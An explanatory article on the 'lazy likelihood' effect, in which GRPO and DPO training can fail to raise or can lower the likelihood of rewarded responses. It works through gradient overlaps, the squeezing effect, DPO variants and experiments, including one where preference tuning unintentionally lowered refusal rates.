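# The lazy likelihood phenomenon: why reinforcement learning does not always make a language model's rewarded responses more likely

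## How a rewarded response can fail to become more likely

Lazy likelihood occurs when training a large language model by reinforcement learning barely raises the probability of a rewarded response, or lowers it. During training, the model answers a prompt, a scoring program or a second model rates the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the first model's parameters. The usual account is that this makes rewarded answers more probable and penalised answers less probable. Developers rely on the method to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. The models do improve, so it is odd that some of their correct answers become less likely.

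*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defined "likelihood displacement" for preference tuning, where the preferred answer can become less likely while the training loss improves. Building on that term, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) coined "Lazy Likelihood Displacement" (LLD) for an effect seen in models training on mathematics problems. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the shorter phrase "lazy likelihood" for the whole family of such findings, from preference tuning to models that call search engines.

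### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products are minute, so researchers work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens:

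ln π(y | x) = ln π(first token | x) + ln π(second token | x, first token) + …

Suppose a model gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.9. The response's log-likelihood is about −105, and its probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶. If every token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the log-likelihood falls by about 11 and the response becomes about 70,000 times less likely. Any one exact text is therefore a negligible part of what a model might write, and its probability can change greatly through changes that are hard to see in a single token.

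### Policy gradients and GRPO

The gradient of a response's log-likelihood is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise that log-likelihood fastest. A policy-gradient method samples responses, multiplies each one's gradient by a number that reflects how good the response was, adds up the results and moves the parameters a small step along the sum. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a positive number makes the sampled action more likely and a negative number makes it less likely. Cheng and colleagues describe the same idea, applied to whole responses, as the commonly accepted explanation of how current methods work. The idea is correct for a small enough step when the update contains only one response, but it can fail when responses share an update, as they nearly always do.

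The multiplier in most current methods is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the average for its prompt. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates it with a learned critic, a second large model that predicts the reward to come at each token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, then

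Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

and every token of the response receives that same advantage.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each incorrect answer 0. If two answers are correct, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.38, and the one incorrect response has a much larger penalty of about −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

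*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the incorrect ones. The update therefore pushes toward a wider gap in log-likelihood between correct and incorrect responses. This gap can widen while both become less likely, provided the log-likelihood of the incorrect responses falls faster.

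GRPO also keeps the importance ratio and clipping from PPO. The importance ratio is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model generated it, and it allows several updates on one batch of responses. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping leaves the gradient unchanged on the first update after sampling, because the parameters have not yet changed and the ratio is one. Clipping may matter in later updates on the same batch, but it cannot explain why a correct response loses probability in a single update on fresh samples.

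### The definition of LLD and the one-step test

Deng and colleagues define LLD for a prompt x and a correct response y⁺. Write π for the model before training and π′ for the model afterwards. LLD occurs if training has improved its objective and yet

ln π′(y⁺ | x) < ln π(y⁺ | x) + ε

where ε is a small constant, zero or above. (The printed definition has the objective going down, as a loss would, although GRPO maximises its objective; the sense is the same.) With ε at zero the condition picks out correct responses that lost probability, which is likelihood displacement in the older sense. A positive ε adds those that gained too little, the "lazy" part of the name. A later paper, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, extends the definition to models that use tools. It adds up the changes over the model's own actions and leaves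 out the text that the tool returned.

The definition does not fix ε, the threshold below which a gain counts as small, and no single value would work, because the size of a gain depends on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate roughly halves every gain, so with a low enough rate any correct response would count as lazy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the same effect, suggests a relative threshold, for example the average increase on all the other questions. This corrects for the learning rate, but unless all questions gain equally, at least one will always fall below that average. Actual decreases in likelihood are easier to interpret than small gains because identifying them requires no threshold.

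To observe the effect, Deng and colleagues use a test that isolates one prompt. They sample eight responses to a question and keep the question only if the group contains both correct and incorrect ones. Starting from the original parameters each time, they make one GRPO update on that group and measure

Δ(x) = (1/N⁺) × Σ [ln π′(yᵢ⁺ | x) − ln π(yᵢ⁺ | x)]

where the sum runs over the N⁺ correct responses and π′ is now the model after the single update. Δ(x) is the average change in log-likelihood of a prompt's correct responses. Because the parameters go back to the same starting point for every question, no earlier update can have caused the change.

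Δ(x) is an average, so it can hide a correct response whose likelihood fell while the likelihood of others rose. It totals each response's change over tokens, so a long response can weigh more than a short one. Ordinary training also puts many prompts in one batch, where responses to other questions move the parameters too. Δ(x) measures only how a group's update changes the likelihood of its own correct responses in one step, whereas LLD is defined by the outcome of training as a whole.

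### Why one response moves another

All responses share the same parameters, so a step that changes the probability of one changes the probability of others. To first order, meaning for a small step, the effect has a simple form. Write gᵢ for the gradient of response i's log-likelihood and η for the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. The update moves the parameters by η times the sum of all Aⱼgⱼ, and the log-likelihood of response i changes by approximately

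η × ( Aᵢ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ Aⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ ), summing over every other response j.

The first term is the response's own push, which always has the same sign as the response's advantage. The common expectation is based on this term alone. Each remaining term is another response's advantage times the gradient overlap, the inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, which is large and positive when the two gradients are long and point the same way. Deng and colleagues derive this identity for whole responses while proving their main theorem, and Cheng and colleagues write it for single tokens.

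An incorrect response has a negative advantage. If its gradient overlaps positively with that of a correct response, penalizing it also pushes down the correct response's likelihood. Researchers call this downward part of the update the negative gradient. Rewarding another correct response with positive overlap pushes that likelihood up, and so does penalizing an incorrect response with negative overlap.

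The smallest example has one correct and one incorrect response, for which GRPO's formula gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1. Let the correct response's gradient have length 1 and the incorrect one's length 2, and let the cosine of the angle between them be 0.6. The overlap is 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In units of the step size:

- the correct response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2;
- the incorrect response changes by −4 + 1.2 = −2.8.

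The objective is the log-likelihood of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one, so it improves by 2.6 even though the correct response becomes less likely. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of the correct response falls by about 2 per cent and that of the incorrect response by about 24 per cent. The lost probability goes to responses that were not in the sample.

Changing only the angle shows how the outcome depends on the overlap:

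| Cosine between gradients | Correct response | Incorrect response | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.45 | +0.1 | −3.1 | +3.2 |
| 0 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +5.0 |
| −0.6 | +2.2 | −5.2 | +7.4 |

At 0.45 the correct response still gains, but only a tenth as much as it would from its own push alone. The objective improves in every row, so plotting it during training would not distinguish the cases.

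We should expect muted gains when the responses in a group are similar. Suppose every pair in a group overlaps by the same amount c. Because the advantages sum to zero, those of all the other responses add up to −Aᵢ, and the change in response i is η × Aᵢ(‖gᵢ‖² − c). A positive c therefore makes every gain smaller. Cheng and colleagues expect the overlap to be positive because responses to the same prompt share many tokens, and the model's internal states are similar as it writes them.

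A correct response becomes less likely only if a further condition holds. In the two-response example, the incorrect response had a longer gradient, and gradients tend to be longer for tokens the model considered improbable. Even when gradients are equally long, a correct response can become less likely if it resembles the incorrect responses more than it resembles the other correct ones, as when it shares nearly all its steps with failed attempts while the other correct responses took a different route.

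### Reward, success rate and the single response

The reward curve can rise even when a particular correct response does not become more likely, because the reward, the total probability of correct responses and the probability of one particular correct response are separate quantities.

The reward curve is an average over the responses sampled in training, usually across many prompts, so it can rise when easy prompts improve even if a hard one gets worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains that for a single prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward equals the total probability of all correct responses. GRPO pushes this total upwards on average. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected GRPO update is the true gradient of the success probability times a factor that depends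 on how often the model already succeeds. This result is an average over all the groups of responses the model might have sampled, so it does not guarantee that the total rises after every update or that any particular correct response becomes more likely.

Lochab and colleagues stress that the objective depends on the total probability of correct responses, not on how that total is divided among them. For example, if a prompt has three correct responses and training moves their probabilities from 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, the success rate rises from 20 to 36 per cent even though two of the three become less likely. Sampling alone can cause part of such a loss. A correct response with a probability of 0.01 has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in a group of eight samples. When it does not appear, it gets no direct update, and its probability tends to fall as others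 rise because all the probabilities must sum to one. LLD is more surprising because it affects correct responses that were sampled and received a positive advantage.

The likelihood of correct responses has also fallen in real training. When Deng and colleagues trained a model that answers questions using a search engine, this likelihood fell steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising.

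Lazy likelihood does not always occur under GRPO. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that GRPO often makes a model more confident in the responses it samples, including incorrect ones, and that the model's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, shrinks. These results may differ from findings of lazy likelihood partly because they measure something else. Confidence here is a per-token average over whatever the model currently writes, whereas Δ(x) measures how an update changes the likelihood of fixed responses. A model can therefore become more confident in its current responses while a correct answer it gave earlier becomes less likely.

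## Preference tuning that lowers the preferred answer

The first reports that a rewarded response can lose probability came from preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people like. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Developers used to train a separate reward model on these pairs, then use it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

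### The DPO loss

Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the dispreferred one, π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. For each pair, DPO minimises

L = −ln σ( β [ r⁺ − r⁻ ] )

where r⁺ = ln π(y⁺ | x) − ln π_ref(y⁺ | x), and r⁻ is the same quantity for y⁻. The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant.

Here r⁺ is the change in the preferred response's log-likelihood since the start of training, and r⁻ is the same quantity for the dispreferred response. The loss depends only on the difference between r⁺ and r⁻. If the preferred response's log-likelihood rises by 2 and the dispreferred one's falls by 6, the difference is 8. If they fall by 20 and 28, the difference is still 8, so the loss is the same.

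The likelihoods of both responses do fall in practice. In an experiment in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, was trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The average log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the dispreferred responses from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. The falls are smaller in practical runs, which last only a few epochs. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take images as well as text, with the likelihood of the preferred response rising slightly early in training and then declining steadily.

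DPO moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the log-likelihood gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. A positive coefficient scales the step and shrinks as the gap between the two log-likelihoods widens. As in the two-response GRPO example above, the preferred response becomes less likely if the gradient overlap ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds the squared length ‖g⁺‖².

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

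In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) attributed the drop in the preferred answer's likelihood to pairs of nearly identical responses, such as two worked sums that differ in one digit. According to *Unintentional Unalignment*, they showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance between the two responses can make the preferred one less likely.

Suppose two responses are identical except for one digit in the middle. The tokens before the digit have the same probability in both, so they cancel out of the loss. The tokens after it are also the same, but they follow slightly different text. Say the model gives one of these later tokens a probability of 0.95 after the right digit and 0.80 after the wrong one. Because the two contexts are similar, an update that changes the token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) in one context will change it in the other too.

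Raising a logit by a small amount δ raises the token's log-probability by δ times one minus its probability. If the token has probability 0.95 in the preferred response and 0.80 in the dispreferred one, the preferred response would gain 0.05δ and the dispreferred one 0.20δ, which narrows the gap. DPO therefore lowers the logit, so the preferred response loses a little likelihood at every such token while the dispreferred response loses more.

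The remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the loss:

L = −ln σ( β [ r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺) ] )

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty applies only when the preferred response is less likely than it was at the start, so it corrects a drop that has already happened. Suppose λ is 5 and the preferred response has lost 2 in log-likelihood, while the dispreferred one has lost 10. The bracket is 8 under DPO but −2 under DPO-Positive, so letting both responses fall this way no longer reduces the loss. LLDS, a later penalty for search agents, has a similar design. Other researchers add an ordinary supervised term, which pushes the preferred response up throughout training.

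### Training on a single token

The preferred response's probability can also fall when each response is only one token long, so shared text cannot be the whole explanation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement, which the model accepts or rejects with one token. They first gave each model supervised training on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and lists some of the tokens that became more likely.

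| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
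| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

(A word can appear as both loser and gainer because models have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a space in front.)

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability does not reliably show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", and "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but that probability moved to other spellings of the same word. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" preferred over "Never".

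Why would training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" make it say "Yes"? A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of its hidden state with a vector that belongs to that token. DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. As an invented example, give each vector two coordinates, one for negative meaning and one for plainness:

- "No" is (2, 1);
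- "Never" is (3, 0);
- "Yes" is (−2, 1).

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). One step in that direction changes the logit of "Yes" by +3, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, but "Yes" gains most, because "Never" is the more negative word and moving away from it also means moving away from negation. The example leaves out the update made to the token vectors in the same step, which always favours the preferred token, "No". Whether "No" rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

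### Similar hidden states and falling refusal rates

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. From their analysis Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for a fall, overlap minus squared length, but uses hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation treats every hidden state as a parameter that training can adjust freely, which is not true of a real network, so the score needed an empirical test.

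For that test, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores, and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict the drops, so similarity between the responses' text seems to matter less than similarity between their hidden states. Some of the score's success may come from response length. Almost all inner products between hidden states are positive, so a pair with a long dispreferred response tends to get a high score.

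Their most worrying result concerns safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt. If only one response was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. When both or neither refused, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, when it should have raised it. The rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts.

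For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability shifted to compliant responses. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered refusal rates again.

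Displacement is usually less harmful than this. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, where a prompt has many good answers and probability lost by the preferred answer can easily move to another good one. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so the lost probability is more likely to move to a wrong one. Several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

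### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, based on the effect of penalising outputs to which the model already assigns low probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With step size η, penalising a token with probability p lowers its logit by η(1 − p). It also raises the logit of each other token by η times that other token's probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

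Suppose there are four possible tokens and the step size is 1:

| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising token D, which had a probability of only 0.01, raised the probability of A by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase came from B and C, which the penalty did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In this example, penalising A, the most likely token, raises the probability of every other token and has no such side effect.

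People or other models usually write the responses in a DPO dataset, so the dispreferred ones are often unlikely under the model being trained, like token D. As DPO makes them even less likely, the squeezing gets stronger.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by tracking the log-likelihood of many kinds of response during DPO. It fell for preferred responses, dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both and random strings of words. To find where the probability had gone, they built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point. The average log-likelihood of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Such a sequence may not be a sensible answer, or even grammatical. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could explain why some models repeat themselves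 after preference tuning.

They also propose a counterintuitive remedy, supervised training on both responses before DPO. The dispreferred response is then no longer unlikely, so penalising it should cause less squeezing. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model's win rate against the standard one rose from 47 per cent before DPO to 69 per cent after four epochs of it. With Claude as judge, it rose from 47 to 60 per cent.

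### Which explanation is right?

By 2024, researchers had proposed two other explanations. Tajwar and colleagues pointed to limited model capacity and to the number of training examples, which might interfere with one another. Rafailov and colleagues pointed to the starting model. Developers usually begin with supervised training on the preferred responses, after which those responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average of ln π − ln π_ref over samples from π_ref is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so any change to the model's distribution lowers the average log-probability of such samples. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response.

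The single-token experiments are evidence that neither explanation is complete. Llama-3-8B has eight billion parameters and was learning from one prompt, so neither limited capacity nor a large number of examples can have made its preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the supervised stage. A fall is not inevitable, since the preferred responses in low-scoring groups became more likely. The KL argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to an average over everything the starting model might write, and preferred responses are a selected set.

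Razin and colleagues prove that adding a preference pair to the training data can lower the probability of another pair's preferred token, even when the two pairs share no tokens.

Their objection to squeezing is that DPO never penalises one response without rewarding another. If both responses are single tokens following the same prompt, and the hidden state stays fixed, the side effects of the reward and the penalty cancel exactly. In the four-token example, rewarding B while penalising D raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.41. They prove that the preferred token can never lose probability in this setting, even though Ren and Sutherland first derived the squeezing effect there.

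Ren replied in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the cancellation is exact only at the first token. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", every later token follows different text, and the leftover squeezing can build up over a long response and many updates. In a toy model with 16 tokens, training on random rewarded and penalised sequences of equal length concentrated probability on a few tokens, while training on rewarded sequences alone spread it out. This result supports the build-up explanation, but the experiment measured the shape of the distributions, not whether a preferred response becomes less likely.

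A more direct test came from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, who weakened the penalty only on responses that were already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies r⁻ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the typical probability of the dispreferred response's tokens. At a typical probability of 0.2 the response keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and at 0.02 it keeps 2 per cent. If squeezing causes the falls, this should stop them. The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M, a small model, on a dataset of human preferences:

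| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised training on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

With the gate, the preferred responses became more likely. This fits the squeezing account but does not prove it, because the gate also slows the growth of the gap as the loss measures it, so the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer. Cal-DPO, which has no gate and instead steers the learned rewards toward fixed targets, did nearly as well.

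In the table, Ren and Sutherland's remedy of supervised training on both responses protected unrelated responses to some extent, as they had reported, but the likelihood of the preferred responses fell as far as before. The better win rates in their experiments therefore do not necessarily mean that this likelihood had stopped falling.

The two main accounts are compatible. Similar hidden states can lower the likelihood of a preferred response within a single pair, and squeezing can lower it further over long responses and many pairs. None of the experiments described here measures how much each contributes in an ordinary training run.

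### Changing the loss or using the difficult pairs

Recent theory also attributes part of the problem to the loss itself. DPO derives from an objective that rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, as measured by the KL divergence. That penalty should cover every possible response, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt.

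At its optimum, the second objective can lower the probability of every response in the data, even the preferred response. For each of these responses, the penalty depends on t ln t, where t is the response's new probability divided by its old one. This function is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, and not at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data, which is likely when the data contain only two responses, the preferred and dispreferred responses both end up with at most 37 per cent of their original probability.

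Pipano and colleagues replace t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. Their method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO. The change removes a reason for the probability to fall but does not guarantee that it will rise. The theorem also describes optimal solutions, which a short training run may never approach.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to filtering out similar pairs because these may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, uses standard training for the clearer pairs. For the difficult ones, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change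 that lowers the probability of both responses fails the check, even if it widens the gap between them. The method improved results on several families of models, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

### Whether fresh samples would help

All this work concerns training on fixed sets of pairs. Ren and Sutherland argued that sampling responses from the current model should reduce squeezing. Most sampled responses are likely under the model, and penalising a likely response frees probability for many others, as with token A. They noted that versions of DPO with fresh samples often outperform those without.

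The preference-tuning studies left open whether drawing new responses from the current model throughout training, as GRPO does, would remove the problem. The refusal experiment gave a reason to doubt that it would, because refusal rates fell even though the pairs came from the model itself, sampled before training. A model's responses to the same prompt are often similar, and similar pairs had caused the damage, so fresh sampling might weaken squeezing without solving the problem of similarity. Experiments on mathematical reasoning in 2025 showed that fresh sampling does not remove the problem, and *SPS* (2026) has since described squeezing under GRPO as well.

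## Mathematical reasoning: penalties on nearly correct answers

At NeurIPS 2025, Deng and colleagues presented the experiments in which they found lazy likelihood under GRPO, even though GRPO trains on freshly sampled responses. They attributed it to GRPO penalising every token of an incorrect response equally, including those in correct steps.

### Updates with and without the penalties

Deng and colleagues ran their one-step test on three small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered competition problems from the MATH dataset, and DeepSeek-1.5B answered harder problems from the AIME, an American invitational competition. In each test, the researchers applied one GRPO update to the original parameters, using a mixed group of eight responses to one question, and measured Δ(x), the average change in log-likelihood of the correct responses.

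They then repeated the test with positive-only training, which sets every negative advantage to zero. This removes the incorrect responses from the update, so the difference in Δ(x) between the two runs measures how much the penalties changed the likelihood of the correct responses.

Under GRPO, DeepSeek-1.5B had a negative Δ(x) on a significant portion of its questions, while the two Qwen models more often showed small gains. Positive-only training produced much larger gains, several times larger on many of the worst-affected questions. The two updates differed only in the penalties, so the penalties must have limited how much the correct responses gained in likelihood.

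For some questions, however, the correct responses of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more likelihood under GRPO than under positive-only training. Deng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The squeezing effect may have moved probability toward correct responses that the model already favoured, or some incorrect responses may have had a negative gradient overlap with the correct ones, so that penalising them made the correct ones more likely.

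Ren, a co-author, describes a similar test in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, using 40 MATH questions and a raised learning rate to make the changes easier to see. Positive-only training again gave larger gains than GRPO on most questions. Ren suggests treating a large gap between the two runs as a sign of LLD. The formal definition needs a threshold for what counts as a small gain, whereas the gap has the advantage of comparing two runs on the same question at the same learning rate. But a response can gain a lot under GRPO and still show a large gap, so the two criteria will not always agree.

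### What the incorrect responses looked like

On the worst-affected questions, the incorrect responses were often nearly right. The Deng and colleagues conference poster sorts most cases into "almost correct" and "format issue". Four of their examples show what this means:

- Asked how many numbers are both prime, below 30 and odd, a model listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, and answered 8 instead of 9.
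- Asked about the graphs of f(x), −f(x) and f(−x), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made its mistake in the last step, where it concluded that f(x) and f(−x) never meet. They always meet at x = 0.
- Asked for the greatest integer satisfying n² − 11n + 24 ≤ 0, Qwen2.5-0.5B found the right answer, 8, but did not put it in the required box.
- Asked how many extra combinations a redesigned lock would allow, DeepSeek-1.5B reached the right answer, 770, several times. It kept checking its work until it ran out of tokens, so the checker found no final answer.

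Marking these responses as incorrect is reasonable, since a model should finish its answer and put it where the user expects it. But GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, so it penalized each token of the lock response's correct calculation as much as each token of the repeated checking that used up its budget.

These examples come from the questions with the smallest likelihood changes. Small models probably give nearly correct answers to many other questions too, and Deng and colleagues do not report how common such answers are on questions where the likelihood of correct responses rose substantially. The examples therefore illustrate the explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

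### A contest between two groups

To explain the effect, Deng and colleagues first rewrite GRPO as a contest between correct and incorrect responses. If p is the share of correct responses in the group, and the reward is 1 or 0, then the mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the advantage formula gives every correct response the weight

w⁺ = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

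and every incorrect response the weight −w⁻, where

w⁻ = p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p / (1 − p)).

On fresh samples, where clipping has no effect, the update follows

w⁺ × (sum of the correct responses' gradients) − w⁻ × (sum of the incorrect responses' gradients).

This resembles DPO, with two groups of responses in place of a single pair.

When two of the eight responses are correct, the weights are the advantages worked out earlier, 1.73 for each correct response and −0.577 for each incorrect one.

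Now suppose one correct response and five incorrect ones open with the same sentence. The tokens in that sentence follow identical text, so their gradients are identical and their weights simply add up:

1 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.577 = −1.15.

The net push on the sentence is downward, even though it is part of a correct response that GRPO meant to reward. Other mixtures give other results:

| Correct responses with the sentence (of 2) | Incorrect responses with the sentence (of 6) | Net push |
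|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |

In general, the push is upward only if the sentence is more common among the correct responses than among the incorrect ones. In the third row, it appears in half of the correct responses and five sixths of the incorrect ones. If a sentence appears in all eight responses, the upward and downward pushes cancel. Cheng and colleagues later based a hypothesis on this cancellation.

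A correct response is most at risk of not becoming more likely when it takes an approach that usually fails on that question. Most of its steps also appear in incorrect responses, so training clearly pushes up the probability of only the few tokens where it avoided the usual mistake.

### Measuring similarity between tokens

Two responses share the same context only up to the first token where they differ. Beyond that point, the same step may appear in both, but after different text. To cover such cases, Deng and colleagues estimate how strongly penalising one token affects another.

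The model multiplies its hidden state h by an output matrix to get the logits. With respect to that matrix, the gradient of a token's log-probability is the hidden state combined with the prediction error, e. The prediction error has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. For the token the model wrote, the entry is one minus its probability, and for every other token it is minus that token's probability. The gradient overlap of two tokens is then a product of two similarities:

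⟨e, e′⟩ × ⟨h, h′⟩.

Suppose that at some point in a correct response the model gave "plus" a probability of 0.6 and "minus" 0.4, and wrote "plus". The prediction error is (0.4, −0.4). An incorrect response reaches a similar point with the same probabilities:

- If it also writes "plus", its prediction error is the same and ⟨e, e′⟩ is 0.32. Penalising this token lowers the likelihood of the correct response.
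- If it writes "minus", its prediction error is (−0.6, 0.6) and ⟨e, e′⟩ is −0.48. Penalising this token raises the likelihood of the correct response.

Here the hidden states are similar in both cases, so the sign of the effect depends on the prediction errors. Its size also depends on the model's confidence. If the model had given "plus" a probability of 0.99 in both responses, ⟨e, e′⟩ would be only 0.0002. Stock phrases that the model is almost certain to write should therefore have little effect through this mechanism, however many responses share them.

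Adding up these products over whole responses gives the group-weighted hidden embedding score (GWHES). For a correct response, the score is

w⁻ × (sum over all tokens of the incorrect responses) − w⁺ × (sum over all tokens of the correct responses),

where each sum compares those tokens with every token of the response being scored. A higher score predicts a smaller gain in log-likelihood, or a larger fall. The CHES score from preference tuning also compares hidden states, but it leaves out the prediction errors and was designed for pairs.

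### The assumptions behind the score

Like the CHES derivation, this one assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely. Under that assumption, updating one response does not change the later hidden states of the others, so responses affect one another almost only through the output matrix. In a real network, responses also share all the layers that compute the hidden states, and the score does not measure influence through those layers.

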